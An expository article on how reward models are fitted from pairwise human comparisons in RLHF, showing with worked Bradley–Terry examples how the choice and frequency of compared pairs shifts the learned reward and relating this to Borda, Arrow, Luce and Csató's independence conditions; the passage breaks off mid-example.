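# How the choice of comparisons shapes a learned reward, and the independence of irrelevant alternatives

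## How a reward is learned from pairwise comparisons

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains AI systems, above all language models, on people's judgements of the systems' outputs. A formula for a helpful or tactful answer is hard to write down, but most people can look at two answers and pick the better one. RLHF uses many such choices to train a reward model, which is a function, usually a neural network, that gives each response to a prompt a single score. Training then shifts the language model towards responses that score well. Choice theorists have long studied how far such scores depend on which options people were shown, and they use the name "independence of irrelevant alternatives" for several different conditions.

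### From one prompt to a trained model

To collect comparisons for the prompt "Why is the sky blue?", a developer samples responses from a language model that already follows instructions, and perhaps a few from other models. If there are four, A might be two plain sentences about scattered sunlight, B a full page on the same physics, C a joke, and D a mistaken claim that the sky reflects the sea. An annotator sees A and B side by side and picks A. This adds one row to the dataset, with the prompt, the chosen response and the rejected response. The row doesn't record how much better A seemed or, often, who the annotator was.

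The developer fits the reward model to many thousands of comparisons spread over many prompts. Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes the usual method, in which the developer adds a small layer to a language model so that it outputs one number for a whole response, then adjusts the network until chosen responses tend to get higher numbers than rejected ones. In the last step, the language model being trained writes new responses, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm makes the high-scoring ones more likely, usually with a penalty for drifting too far from the starting model. No annotator looks at these new responses, so the annotators' choices affect them only through the fitted scores.

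The annotator can be a person or a language model, and the arithmetic is the same either way. Lambert reports that most of the popular datasets for the direct methods described later now come from a strong language model that judges the outputs of other models.

### The Bradley–Terry model and a fit by hand

Going from choices to scores takes an assumption about how scores produce choices. The usual one is the Bradley–Terry model, under which response i beats response j with probability

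P(i beats j) = σ(r_i − r_j), where σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^(−t)).

Here r_i is the score of response i. If two responses have equal scores, each wins half the time. The higher-scoring response wins about 73% of the time if the gap is 1, and about 95% if it is 3. If response i leads by t, its odds of winning are e^t to 1. Zermelo published the model in 1928 while working on chess. It is named after Bradley and Terry, who rediscovered it independently in 1952, as Hamilton, Tawn and Firth recount in *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model* (2023).

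To fit the scores, the developer minimises the negative log-likelihood, to which each row contributes −log σ(r_chosen − r_rejected). This term falls as the probability the scores give to the actual choice rises, from 2.30 at 10% to 0.11 at 90%. The scores with the smallest total make the recorded choices most probable.

Suppose 100 annotators compare A with B and 75 of them choose A. Write d for the gap r_A − r_B. The loss is

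L(d) = −75 log σ(d) − 25 log(1 − σ(d)),

and its slope works out to 100σ(d) − 75. The slope is zero where σ(d) = 0.75, that is, where d = log(0.75/0.25) = log 3, or about 1.10. Had A won all 100 comparisons, the slope would have stayed negative at every d and the best gap would have been infinite. Hamilton and colleagues rule this case out with an old condition: however one splits the items into two groups, each group must contain something that has beaten something in the other at least once.

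The comparisons determine only the difference between the scores of two responses. Scores of 101.10 and 100 fit the data exactly as well as 1.10 and 0, because the added 100 cancels in the subtraction. A score of 3 therefore has no meaning on its own. The comparisons also don't set a common zero for different prompts, since annotators choose only between responses to the same prompt.

If B beats C, the joke, in 60 of 100 comparisons, the gap between their scores is log 1.5, or about 0.41. With C at zero, B scores 0.41 and A scores 1.50. These scores imply that A beats C at odds of 3 × 1.5 = 4.5 to 1, or 82% of the time, though nobody has compared A with C. This inference is useful when the assumption holds. But if people would in fact choose A over C only 70% of the time, because some of them like the joke, no three scores can match all three percentages.

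There is an exact test for this, the product rule. Go round any three items in one direction and multiply the probabilities, then do the same in the other direction. Bradley–Terry requires

p_AB × p_BC × p_CA = p_AC × p_CB × p_BA,

where p_AB is the probability that A beats B. In the example the left side is 0.75 × 0.6 × 0.3 = 0.135 and the right side is 0.7 × 0.4 × 0.25 = 0.07. Hamilton and colleagues show that the rule, applied to every triple, is enough to derive the model, so it loses nothing as a test. Misspecification is the situation in which no reward in the allowed class reproduces all the true pairwise choice probabilities.

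Some datasets avoid misspecification by construction. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026) prove in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* that Bradley–Terry holds exactly if, for each prompt, the chosen response comes from one source and the rejected response comes independently from another. The score is then the logarithm of the ratio of the first source's probability of writing the response to the second's. This is close to current practice. Lambert notes that the preference data for the open models Olmo 3 and SmolLM 3 took chosen responses from a large Qwen 3 model and rejected ones from a very small one. If the draws are independent, a reward fitted to such pairs can be perfectly specified and still measure only how much a text resembles the larger model's writing.

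### Candidates, graph and frequencies

A prompt's candidate set is the set of responses that can appear in a comparison, which here are A, B, C and D. The comparison graph has a line between two responses if annotators compared them. It can be drawn with A, B, C and D at the corners of a square, clockwise from the top left.

Four responses, A, B, C and D, make six possible pairs. Suppose a team collects 1,000 comparisons: 500 between A and B, 300 between B and C, and 200 between C and D. Its comparison graph links A to B, B to C, and C to D. The pair frequency w_ij is the share of all comparisons that are between i and j, so w_AB = 0.5, w_BC = 0.3, w_CD = 0.2 and the other three are zero. A second team with the same four candidates might compare A with each of the others about 333 times, which makes its graph a star with A at the centre. The candidate set, the comparison graph and the pair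 frequencies together make up the query design.

The data can determine the gap between two responses only if a path of comparisons connects them in the graph. The first team's comparisons form a path from A to D, so adding the gaps along it gives every response a score relative to every other. Without the comparisons between B and C, the graph would split into two pieces. The remaining data would still determine the gap between A and B and the gap between C and D, but any distance between the two pairs would fit the data equally well.

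Comparing every pair, as in a round-robin sports league, would avoid this, but *Recent advances in the Bradley--Terry Model* (2026) points out that it requires too many comparisons when there are many items. Most designs therefore leave pairs out, and which ones they omit can depend on what is convenient in the data pipeline. One common method samples N responses to a prompt and uses the best as the chosen response. *Reward Learning from Best-of-$N$ Preference Data* (2026) finds that, as N grows, pairing this winner with an independently drawn response gives a graph that approaches a star, while pairing a best response with a worst one gives a graph that approaches a single line.

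The frequencies enter through the loss. To see how, one needs a measure of the error in using one coin-flip probability in place of another. The Kullback–Leibler divergence between a true probability p and a model's probability q is

KL(p, q) = p log(p/q) + (1 − p) log((1 − p)/(1 − q)).

The divergence KL(p, q) is the average extra log-loss per flip from predicting probability q when the true probability is p. It is zero when q equals p and positive otherwise. If people choose A over B 75% of the time, predicting 50% adds 0.13 to the loss per comparison, predicting 90% adds 0.09, and predicting 99% adds 0.60, so the loss rises quickly with overconfidence. Pukdee and colleagues show that the expected Bradley–Terry loss is, up to constants that do not depend on the scores, the average of KL(p_ij, σ(r_i − r_j)) over pairs, weighted by each pair's frequency w_ij. Fitting the reward is therefore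 a weighted projection, which finds the reward whose predicted choice probabilities are closest to the true ones under those weights.

### The same fit without a reward model, and on a leaderboard

Direct preference optimization, or DPO, drops the separate reward model. The method, which *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) introduced, rests on a known solution to the last step of RLHF. Suppose training aims for high reward minus β times the Kullback–Leibler divergence from a reference model, this time taken over all possible responses. The best language model π then gives each response y a probability proportional to π_ref(y) × e^(r(y)/β), where π_ref is the reference model. Solving for the reward gives

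r(y) = β log(π(y)/π_ref(y)) + a constant,

and the constant is the same for every response to the prompt, so it cancels in the Bradley–Terry formula. The developer can therefore put β times the log-ratio where the score used to be, and train the language model on the comparisons directly.

DPO is simpler than reinforcement learning and takes less compute. Lambert judges its results to be slightly behind, but many well-known models have used it. It still fits a Bradley–Terry reward, and a small β magnifies the differences in that reward. If annotators prefer A to B three to one, the reward gap is log 3, and with β = 0.1 the ideal model multiplies the reference model's odds of writing A over B by 3^10, or 59,049. If the reference model was equally likely to write either, the ideal model would almost always write A rather than B.

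Chatbot Arena, renamed Arena in January 2026, is a public website where a visitor types a prompt, reads answers from two anonymous language models and votes for the better one. Its leaderboard ranks whole models using the same kind of fit. Chiang, Zheng and colleagues described the method in *Chatbot Arena* (2024). They set one model's score to zero because only differences between scores matter.

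### Annotators who want different things

The model can be misspecified even when annotators are careful and consistent. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues, 2025) divides the population into types, each with its own reward function. For a question about the sky, a parent with a small child may want A and a physics student may want B. Each type can follow Bradley–Terry exactly. But if the dataset does not record who made each choice, the fit can use only the population's choice probability for each pair, which is the average of the types' probabilities. Averaging the probabilities gives a different answer from averaging the scores and then applying σ, because σ is nonlinear.

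To prove that such a mixture need not be Bradley–Terry, Shirali and colleagues take two equally common types and three responses, X, Y and Z. One type scores the responses 1, 2 and 3, and the other scores them 1, 2 and 4. Averaged over the types, X beats Y with probability 0.269, Y beats Z with probability 0.194 and Z beats X with probability 0.917. The product of these probabilities is 0.0478, while the product for the reverse outcomes is 0.0491. The product rule requires the two to be equal, so the mixture is not Bradley–Terry, though it is very close. Bradley–Terry scores that match the first two probabilities would predict that Z beats X 91.9% of the time, and the true figure is 91.7%, a difference too small for a practitioner to notice.

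These two types agree on the ranking, however, and differ only in how much they like Z. The failure grows when people want opposite things. In another example from the same paper, one type scores X, Y and Z at 6, 1 and 4, and the other at 3, 9 and 4. Half the population belongs to each. Putting those rewards through the Bradley–Terry formula and averaging gives:

| Choice | First type | Second type | Population |
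|---|---|---|---|
| X over Z | 88.1% | 26.9% | 57.5% |
| Y over Z | 4.7% | 99.3% | 52.0% |
| X over Y | 99.3% | 0.2% | 49.8% |

The population's majority preferences form a consistent ranking, with Y just ahead of X and both ahead of Z. But no three scores reproduce the last column. Scores that match the two comparisons with Z imply that X beats Y 55.5% of the time, when X actually wins slightly less than half of their direct comparisons.

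With a limited budget, it would be reasonable either to compare X with Y directly or to compare each of them only with Z. If two teams ask the same people about the same responses but choose different pairs, will they learn the same reward?

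## Working out what the fitted reward estimates

Two teams that choose different pairs will usually learn different rewards, and collecting more data does not remove the difference. This is because, even without sampling error, the equations that determine the fitted scores depend on how often each pair is compared.

### The equations behind the fit

Take one prompt with n candidate responses, and let each response have its own free score. Write p_ij for the true probability that a randomly chosen annotator prefers i to j. As the dataset grows, the observed win rates settle at these probabilities and the loss per comparison settles at

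L(r) = −Σ w_ij [p_ij log σ(r_i − r_j) + p_ji log σ(r_j − r_i)],

where the sum runs over pairs. The number of comparisons no longer appears. Only people's choices and the query design remain.

At the minimum, the slope of L with respect to each score is zero. Changing r_i affects only the pairs that include i. The slope of log σ(t) is 1 − σ(t), so the pair i, j contributes w_ij[σ(r_i − r_j) − p_ij] to the slope. Setting the total to zero gives one equation for each response i:

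Σ_j w_ij p_ij = Σ_j w_ij σ(r_i − r_j).

These are the likelihood equations. The left side is the share of all comparisons that response i wins, and the right side is the share that the fitted scores predict it will win. The fit therefore matches every response's total wins, but it can still be wrong about individual pairings, because it can overstate a response's chances against one opponent and understate them against another as long as the errors cancel.

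The loss is convex in the scores. If the comparison graph is connected and each option in every compared pair wins some of the time, exactly one set of score gaps solves the equations.

Fitting scores to n responses gives n equations, one of which is redundant because wins always add up to the number of comparisons. The other n − 1 determine the n − 1 independent gaps between scores. But n responses form n(n − 1)/2 pairs, so with ten responses and every pair compared, the fit reduces 45 probabilities to nine gaps. If Bradley–Terry holds, those nine gaps determine all 45 probabilities, so the fit loses no information. Otherwise it must lose some, and the frequencies w_ij determine what is lost.

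### When the frequencies matter

The weighted projection gives a second view of the same minimum. In their proof, Pukdee and colleagues split the loss into two sums:

L(r) = Σ w_ij H(p_ij) + Σ w_ij KL(p_ij, σ(r_i − r_j)).

Here H(p) = −p log p − (1 − p) log(1 − p) is the entropy, the loss that remains when the predicted probability is the true one. The first sum doesn't involve the scores, so minimising L means minimising the second sum.

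If some reward reproduces the true probability on every compared pair, it brings the second sum to its minimum of zero. This holds for any frequencies, as long as none of those pairs has a frequency of zero. Two teams with very different frequencies will therefore learn the same reward, though the frequencies affect how quickly their estimates settle.

Now suppose no reward fits every pair exactly, so the best fit gets at least one pair wrong, say i and j. If the team asks about that pair more often and leaves the other pairs in their old proportions, the equation for response i gains an extra term, the added frequency times the error on the pair. That term isn't zero, so the old scores no longer solve the equation. Changing the frequency of any pair that the fit gets wrong therefore changes the reward.

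If a comparison graph has no loops, as with a path or a star, the scores can match every compared pair exactly, whatever people prefer, because each new edge adds one response with its own free score. A perfect fit on such a graph is therefore no evidence for Bradley–Terry. How often each pair is compared doesn't affect the scores, but the choice of edges has a large effect, because the score gap between two responses that weren't compared is the sum of the gaps along the path between them.

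### Three responses under four designs

Shirali and colleagues show all of this with three responses in a variant of their two-type example. Half the annotators value y1, y2 and y3 at 6, 1 and 2, and the other half value them at 3, 9 and 2, so no one likes y3 best. Each annotator's choices follow the Bradley–Terry model exactly.

Averaging the two types' choice probabilities gives the population's:

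- y1 beats y2 with probability (σ(5) + σ(−6))/2 = (0.9933 + 0.0025)/2 = 0.498.
- y1 beats y3 with probability (σ(4) + σ(1))/2 = (0.9820 + 0.7311)/2 = 0.857.
- y2 beats y3 with probability (σ(−1) + σ(7))/2 = (0.2689 + 0.9991)/2 = 0.634.

The majority preferences are consistent, with y2 narrowly beating y1 and both beating y3. Four teams each collect unlimited data from this population, using their own designs, to estimate the gap r_1 − r_2.

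The first team compares only y1 with y2. Its gap is log(0.498/0.502), or −0.008, which reproduces the even split.

The second team asks only about the two pairs that include y3, so it never compares y1 with y2. Its comparison graph has no loop, so the fitted reward matches the choice rates for both pairs exactly. The reward gap between y1 and y3 is log(0.857/0.143) = 1.787, and the gap between y2 and y3 is log(0.634/0.366) = 0.549. Subtracting gives r_1 − r_2 = 1.237. This reward predicts that people would choose y1 over y2 about 78% of the time.

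The third team compares all three pairs equally often. With r_3 set to zero, two likelihood equations remain:

σ(r_1 − r_2) + σ(r_1) = 0.498 + 0.857 = 1.354,

σ(r_2 − r_1) + σ(r_2) = 0.502 + 0.634 = 1.136.

(The totals come from unrounded probabilities.) The equations have no simple solution, but a few rounds of trial and error give r_1 = 1.239 and r_2 = 0.920, a gap of 0.319. The predicted probabilities are 57.9% for y1 over y2, 77.5% for y1 over y3 and 71.5% for y2 over y3. Each is off by 8.1 percentage points.

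Each response in a triangle belongs to two pairs. In its likelihood equation, the errors on those two pairs cancel once each is multiplied by how often the pair is compared. Frequency times error therefore has the same size on all three pairs, so the errors are equal in size when the pairs are compared equally often. If a team asks about one pair ten times as often as each of the others, the error on that pair is a tenth of the error on the others.

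The fourth team uses this freedom and asks about y1 against y2 w times as often as about each of the other pairs. As w grows, the gap slides from the third team's answer towards the first team's. The order flips where r_1 = r_2. At that point y1 and y2 have the same predicted record, since they meet each other evenly and meet y3 equally often with equal chances. Their actual records must then match too:

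w × p_12 + p_13 = w × p_21 + p_23,

so w = (p_13 − p_23)/(p_21 − p_12) = 0.2225/0.00422 = 52.7. The direct pair has to take up more than 96% of all comparisons before the fit ranks the two responses as the majority does.

| Design | r_1 − r_2 | Predicted chance that y1 beats y2 |
|---|---|---|
| y1 against y2 only | −0.008 | 49.8% |
| Direct pair 100 times as often as each other pair | −0.004 | 49.9% |
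| Direct pair 10 times as often | +0.035 | 50.9% |
| All three pairs equally often | +0.319 | 57.9% |
| Only the two pairs with y3 | +1.237 | 77.5% |

The true figure is 49.8% in every row. It hardly matters which of two evenly matched responses comes first, so the change of sign is less serious than the size of the gap, which training magnifies. With β = 0.1 and a reference model equally likely to write either response, the ideal language model writes y1 and y2 about equally often under the first design. It favours y1 by 24 to 1 under the third team's reward and by more than 230,000 to 1 under the second team's, even though the people behind all these rewards are indifferent on average.

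More data would not remove this discrepancy. If the second team divides its comparisons evenly between its two pairs, its 95% confidence interval for the gap is about 1.24 ± 0.10 after 10,000 comparisons and about 1.24 ± 0.01 after a million. The interval narrows around a value far from −0.008. A held-out test set built with the same design would not reveal the discrepancy either, because it would contain only pairs that the reward predicts perfectly.

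We can use the product rule to predict how far the first two teams will disagree. The product p_12 × p_23 × p_31 is 0.045, and the product in the other direction is 0.157, which is 3.48 times as large. The logarithm of that ratio is 1.25, which equals the difference between the direct gap of −0.008 and the indirect gap of 1.237. This holds for any triple, because the logarithm of each odds ratio is a score gap, and the logarithm of the ratio of the two products is the sum of those gaps round the loop. In the earlier mixture whose two types agreed on the ranking, a direct and an indirect comparison would give gaps only about 0.03 apart. The harm from a poor choice of pairs therefore depends on how badly the model is misspecified.

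### A test of convergence to the projection

The third team's errors form a circular pattern that a training experiment can exploit. Relative to the team's fitted reward, the real population gives y2 an extra 8.1 points against y1, y1 an extra 8.1 against y3, and y3 an extra 8.1 against y2. Each response gains against one opponent exactly what it loses against the other, which leaves its total wins unchanged. The likelihood equations depend only on total wins, so when all pairs are equally frequent, a population with this circular component leads to the same reward as one without it.

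Pukdee and colleagues built their test on this fact. They used 16 random items as both prompts and responses, and used a small neural network to define a target score for each prompt–response combination. One dataset followed Bradley–Terry with these target scores. To make the other, they added circular preferences on up to 20 triples of responses per prompt, making the choices of a over b, b over c and c over a all somewhat more likely or all somewhat less likely. They scaled each change to the pair's frequency so that the gains and losses still cancelled. If training finds the weighted projection, networks trained on either dataset should approach the same target.

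They did, as these averages over five runs show:

| Comparisons | Distance from target score, Bradley–Terry data | Distance from target score, circular data | Error in choice probabilities, Bradley–Terry data | Error in choice probabilities, circular data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 128 | 0.242 | 0.253 | 6.9 points | 10.2 points |
| 2,048 | 0.191 | 0.210 | 5.4 points | 9.2 points |
| 131,072 | 0.098 | 0.073 | 2.8 points | 6.6 points |

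The distance is a root-mean-square error in the scores, and the error in probabilities is a mean absolute error. On the circular data, the scores kept getting closer to the target, but the predicted probabilities stayed well off because no reward can express part of people's preferences. Neither error had levelled off at the largest sample, so 6.6 points is not the final figure.

The experiment supports the theorem when the fitted model is a network rather than a table of free scores. It does not test the effect of the query design, because the construction holds every pair's frequency fixed. The target does not change only because the circular component balances at those frequencies. At other frequencies it would shift the target, as it does for the fourth team.

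### When the fitted order is the Borda order

In one common design, the fitted order has a simple description. Suppose the developer samples both responses in each comparison independently from one distribution μ, for instance by running the same language model twice with the same settings. Write μ_i for the probability that a draw produces response i. The pair i, j then occurs with frequency proportional to μ_i μ_j. Put this into the likelihood equation for response i and divide both sides by μ_i. Then add μ_i/2 to both sides, which amounts to treating two copies of the same response as a tie. The result is

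Σ_j μ_j p_ij = Σ_j μ_j σ(r_i − r_j), with p_ii = 1/2.

The left side is the Borda score of response i, the probability that it beats an opponent drawn at random from μ. The name comes from Jean-Charles de Borda, an eighteenth-century advocate of a voting rule that gives a candidate points for every rival ranked below them. For the right side, define

F(t) = Σ_j μ_j σ(t − r_j).

Every term increases with t, so F does too. F is also the same function for every response, because the sum runs over all the candidates with the same weights. By the equation, the Borda score of i equals F(r_i), so one response has a higher Borda score than another exactly when it has a higher fitted score.

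Halpern, Micha and colleagues give this proof in their survey, *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026). They trace the underlying equation to Zermelo and name several later authors who found or restated it under the assumption that Bradley–Terry holds. Rajkumar and Agarwal, in *A Statistical Convergence Perspective of Algorithms for Rank Aggregation from Pairwise Data* (2014), replaced that assumption with a weaker condition, which they call low noise. They proved that under this condition a version of the Borda count and the Bradley–Terry fit both converge to an optimal ranking. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, in *Distributional Preference Learning* (2023), brought the result to RLHF. They consider any "hidden context", meaning anything that affects an annotator's choice but that the reward model does not receive as input, such as the annotator's identity or the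 instructions the annotator was following.

The third team's design is a case of independent draws, with μ uniform over the three responses. The Borda scores are 0.618 for y1, 0.545 for y2 and 0.336 for y3, and the fitted scores of 1.239, 0.920 and 0 rank the responses in the same order. y1 ranks first, even though y2 is preferred to it slightly more often than not, because y1 is preferred to y3 much more often than y2 is.

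The theorem covers only the order of the fitted scores. The distances between them have no such simple interpretation, because F depends on μ and on all the fitted scores. Shirali and colleagues show that for DPO, the ratio π(y)/π_ref(y) follows the Borda order. Training therefore multiplies the probability of the response with the highest Borda score by the largest factor, but the model may still produce another response more often if the reference model gave it a much higher probability.

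Siththaranjan and colleagues also prove the result for a fit with a penalty of (λ/2)Σ r_i², assuming that annotators see uniformly random pairs. The penalty adds λr_i to each equation. This term is the same increasing function of the score for every response, so the argument still holds. The penalty also keeps the scores finite when a response wins every comparison.

That can easily happen when developers reduce the votes on each pair to a single majority label before they fit the reward, as Halpern and colleagues note many do. The fit then ranks responses by how many opponents they beat by majority, which voting theorists call the Copeland rule. In the three-response example, y2's 50.2% against y1 becomes 100%. Because y2 beats two opponents and y1 beats one, a penalised fit to all three pairs now puts y2 first, whereas the raw votes put y1 first. Using majority labels changes the choice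 probabilities that go into the fit, but not how often each pair is compared.

### Why other pair frequencies break the proof

The proof works because every response faces the same mix of opponents. With other comparison frequencies, we can still divide each response's equation by its total number of comparisons. The left side is then the response's win rate against the opponents it met, and the right side is an increasing function of its score. But this function now varies between responses because it depends on their opponents, so a 60% win rate against strong opponents can go with a higher score than a 70% win rate against weak ones.

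The three responses give a counterexample in which the fitted order disagrees with both the win rates and the Borda scores. Suppose a fifth team compares y1 with y2 and y1 with y3 equally often, but never compares y2 with y3. The comparison graph is a star with y1 at the centre, so the fit matches both pairs exactly and puts y2 ahead of y1 by 0.008. But y1 wins 68% of its comparisons and y2 wins 50%, and y1 also has the higher Borda score under uniform draws. The fit also puts y2 ahead of y3 by 1.795, which predicts that y2 beats y3 86% of the time, while the true rate is 63%.

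Many real datasets depart from independent draws in this way. For example, if a developer always pairs a response from a strong model with one from a weak model, responses typical of one model are mostly compared with responses typical of the other. The Borda theorem does not apply to such data, but the likelihood equations and the projection still do.

Even with independent draws, the ordering depends on μ, so changing how often the sampler produces one candidate can reorder the others. The proof also assumes that each response's score can be set separately, whereas a neural network's shared parameters link the scores of different responses.

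### Borda scores and average rewards

In the running example, the third team's fit doesn't recover the average of people's rewards. Averaged over the two types, y1 is worth 4.5, y2 is worth 5 and y3 is worth 2, so y2 should come first, but the fit puts y1 first.

The Borda score and the average reward differ in how they treat strength of feeling. Siththaranjan and colleagues work this out for annotators who always choose the option they value more. In that case, an option's Borda score is its average percentile across people, where its percentile for each person is the fraction of the other options it beats in that person's ranking. The average reward instead averages the raw values people give the option. However much someone loves an option, it can't score above the top percentile in their ranking.

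Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions, the fitted reward ranks options in the same order as their average value to annotators. They assume that pairs are chosen uniformly at random, and that each option's value to an annotator is its average value plus a random deviation reflecting individual taste. They also assume that the deviations are independent across options, all have the same distribution, and satisfy a mild condition near zero. The two orders can differ when some responses divide people more than others do.

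The fitted reward can rank options differently from their average values even when every majority preference agrees with those averages. In one counterexample, 60% of people value option a at 10 and the rest value it at 0. Option b is worth 3 to 90% of people and 1 to the others, and option c is worth 2 to everyone. The averages are 6 for a, 2.8 for b and 2 for c, and the majorities give the same order, since a beats b 60% of the time, a beats c 60% of the time, and b beats c 90% of the time. But the Borda scores are 0.57 for a, 0.60 for b and 0.33 for c, so the fit ranks b first. Option b leads because it beats c more often than a does. A team that compared only a with b would have ranked a first, in line with both the majority and the average.

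Halpern and colleagues describe the tendency as a preference for broad acceptability over strong but divided support. Whether that is a fault depends on the purpose. A reward that favours responses few people object to may suit a general assistant, and a rule that followed the most intense preferences could let a small group with extreme views decide the outcome. The effect can also be slight. In an example from Shirali and colleagues, one type of reader strongly prefers long summaries, a second strongly prefers short ones, and a third mildly prefers medium ones. Medium summaries have the lowest average reward and the highest Borda score, but they beat each of the others only 50.3% of the time. Under uniform sampling, their fitted reward is only 0.013 higher than that of the others. Even with β = 0.1, this difference raises their odds by only about 14%.

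A simulation by Siththaranjan and colleagues shows a much larger divergence. The options are numbers between 0 and 1. An option a below 0.8 is worth a to everyone. An option a above 0.8 is worth 2a to half the people and nothing to the rest, so its average value is still a, and the average rises smoothly across the whole range. But the Borda score falls from about 0.90 for options just below 0.8 to about 0.45 for options just above it, because half the people rank the options above 0.8 last. Standard training produced a reward that closely followed the Borda score.

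No choice of pairs would fix this. Suppose option a is worth 0 to everyone. In one population, b is worth 3 to half the people and −1 to the other half, so its average is 1. In another, b is worth 1 to half the people and −3 to the other half, so its average is −1. If annotators always pick the option they value more, both populations split evenly between a and b. As Siththaranjan and colleagues conclude, no algorithm given only anonymous choices can tell the two populations apart, even with unlimited data. Shirali and colleagues extend this impossibility to annotators who choose probabilistically, as Bradley–Terry annotators do. They also show that knowing which choices came from the same person allows a partial correction, because it reveals how much people's reward gaps vary.

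## Deciding which independence condition to require

Some researchers criticise reward learning for assuming independence of irrelevant alternatives, and others criticise it for violating that condition. Both are right, because they mean different conditions by that name. A fitted Bradley–Terry reward always satisfies Luce's choice axiom, which is about the odds of choosing one option over another. The procedure that produces the reward violates Arrow's independence condition and independence of irrelevant matches, which are about how a ranking responds to changes in the data. A team that wants irrelevant responses to have no influence has to decide which condition to require and what to give up for it.

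### Arrow's condition

The economist Kenneth Arrow studied rules that turn individuals' rankings into one collective ranking. Suppose people rank the same candidates on two occasions, and each person puts x and y in the same order both times. A rule meets Arrow's independence condition if it puts x and y in the same collective order both times, no matter where people place the other candidates.

Maskin (2024), in *Borda's Rule and Arrow's Independence Condition*, shows how the Borda count breaks the condition. With three candidates, the count gives three points for a first place, two for a second and one for a third. In Maskin's example, 45% of voters rank the candidates x, z, y, and the other 55% rank them y, x, z. For every 100 voters, x gets 245 points, y gets 210 and z gets 145. If the 45% move z to last place, y rises to 255 points and x stays at 245, so y overtakes x even though no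 voter has changed how they rank x against y.

A Bradley–Terry fit does the same thing if annotators always choose the option they rank higher and the team compares all three pairs equally often. Before the change, x beats y 45% of the time, y beats z 55% of the time and x always beats z. The fit scores x above y by 0.53. After the change, z loses every comparison, so its score falls without limit and it stops affecting the other two. The score of x minus the score of y becomes log(45/55), or −0.20, which puts y ahead. The query design is the same in both cases, and only people's opinion of z differs.

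Arrow worked with a fixed list of candidates, but the condition also bears on new ones. Maskin treats a candidate who isn't running as one whom everybody ranks last. This works for the Bradley–Terry fit too, because the gap of −0.20 with z in last place is the same gap a team would get by comparing only x and y. If the team then adds a z that 45% of people place between x and y, the fit puts x ahead. In the earlier example, adding y3 reversed the order of y1 and y2 in the same way.

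### Luce's choice axiom

The psychologist R. Duncan Luce proposed his axiom in 1959 for the probabilities with which people choose from a menu. Write P(x | S) for the probability that someone picks x when the options on offer are the set S. The axiom requires that, for any two menus S and T that both contain x and y,

P(x | S) / P(y | S) = P(x | T) / P(y | T).

*RLHF and IIA* (Xu, Dong and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a chatbot that guesses a person's favourite pet. Half the population loves dogs and half loves cats. Offered "dog" and "cat", people choose each half the time, so the odds are 1 to 1. When "feline" is added as a third option, dog lovers still choose "dog", while cat lovers split evenly between the two words for the same animal, so the shares become 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4. The odds of "dog" over "cat" are now 2 to 1, which the axiom forbids. If the population obeyed the axiom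 and split evenly between any two of the words, it would choose each of the three a third of the time, so a sixth of all people would have to stop choosing "dog" when a synonym for "cat" was added.

Bradley–Terry extends to larger menus by giving each option a probability proportional to e^r, where r is its score. The odds of x over y are then e^(r_x − r_y), and no other option appears in the formula. Any fixed reward therefore obeys Luce's axiom, even if it was fitted to people whose choices violate the axiom. The axiom doesn't prevent the reversals in Maskin's example, because there the team refits the reward and the scores change.

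Pairwise data can't test the axiom directly. A direct test compares the odds of x over y with and without a third option, which requires two different menus that both contain x and y, but two different pairs have at most one response in common. The data can test only one of the axiom's consequences, the product rule.

### Irrelevant matches and pair frequencies

Independence of irrelevant matches comes from the study of tournaments. Csató (2018), in *An impossibility theorem for paired comparisons*, states it for four different competitors i, j, k and l. If only the matches between k and l change, the order of i and j must stay the same. The condition therefore applies only when there are at least four competitors.

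Independence of irrelevant matches is weaker than Arrow's condition when a rule uses only pairwise results. Under Arrow's condition, the order of i and j can depend only on how people compare those two. Independence of irrelevant matches also allows the order to depend on how i and j do against k and l, but not on how k does against l. Ranking responses by their total wins satisfies it, since a match between k and l adds nothing to the totals of i and j. In Maskin's example, only the results of y against z change. Since y is one of the two options being ranked, independence of irrelevant matches doesn't apply.

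None of these conditions covers the fourth team's reversed ranking in the three-response example, where the team kept the same people, candidates and pairs and changed only how often it compared y1 with y2. Arrow's condition is about changes in what people prefer, Luce's is about changes in the menu, and three responses are too few for an irrelevant match. A separate condition, invariance to pair frequencies, does cover it. It requires the reward to stay the same if people's choice probabilities and the set of compared pairs stay the same, however the team divides its comparisons among those pairs.

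| Condition | What changes | What must not change | Does Bradley–Terry meet it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Luce's choice axiom | The other options on the menu | The odds between two options | Always, for a fixed reward |
| Arrow's independence condition | People's opinion of a third response, or its presence in the candidate set | The order of the other two | No |
| Independence of irrelevant matches | The results of comparisons between two other responses | The order of the first two | Not in general, but yes if the team compares every pair equally often |
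| Invariance to pair frequencies | How often the team compares each pair | The whole reward | Only if the reward can match every compared pair exactly |

Invariance to frequencies is the easiest of these to defend. The frequencies usually reflect how a team spent its budget or which models were cheap to run, and neither has anything to do with what people want. The condition is harder to defend when a team sets the frequencies on purpose, for instance because it cares most about errors on the pairs a deployed system will face.

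A team can also get this invariance without Arrow's condition. It can estimate each pair's choice probability from that pair's own comparisons, then compute Borda scores with weights fixed in advance. Extra comparisons on a pair then make its estimate more precise without giving the pair more influence. This requires comparing every pair. A team can also choose weights deliberately. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) cites a result by Hollender and Kraiczy that a suitable reweighting of the Bradley–Terry loss makes the fit respect unanimous preferences and consistent majorities.

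### Csató's impossibility theorem

Csató proves that no ranking method for incomplete comparisons satisfies both independence of irrelevant matches and self-consistency. Self-consistency means that a competitor with better results against equally strong opponents, or equal results against stronger ones, should rank higher. The method's own scores determine how strong each opponent is.

The property applies only to competitors with the same number of comparisons. Suppose the comparisons of two such competitors, i and j, can be paired one-to-one so that, in every pair, i's result is at least as good as j's and i's opponent ranks at least as high as j's. Then i must rank at least as high as j. If i also has a strictly better result or a strictly higher-ranked opponent in at least one pair, i must rank strictly higher than j.

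Csató's counterexample has four competitors in a ring, where 1 plays 2, 2 plays 3, 3 plays 4 and 4 plays 1. Every match is a draw except that 4 beats 3. In preference data, a draw corresponds to an even split among annotators, and 4's win corresponds to a unanimous choice. Assume that a method is self-consistent.

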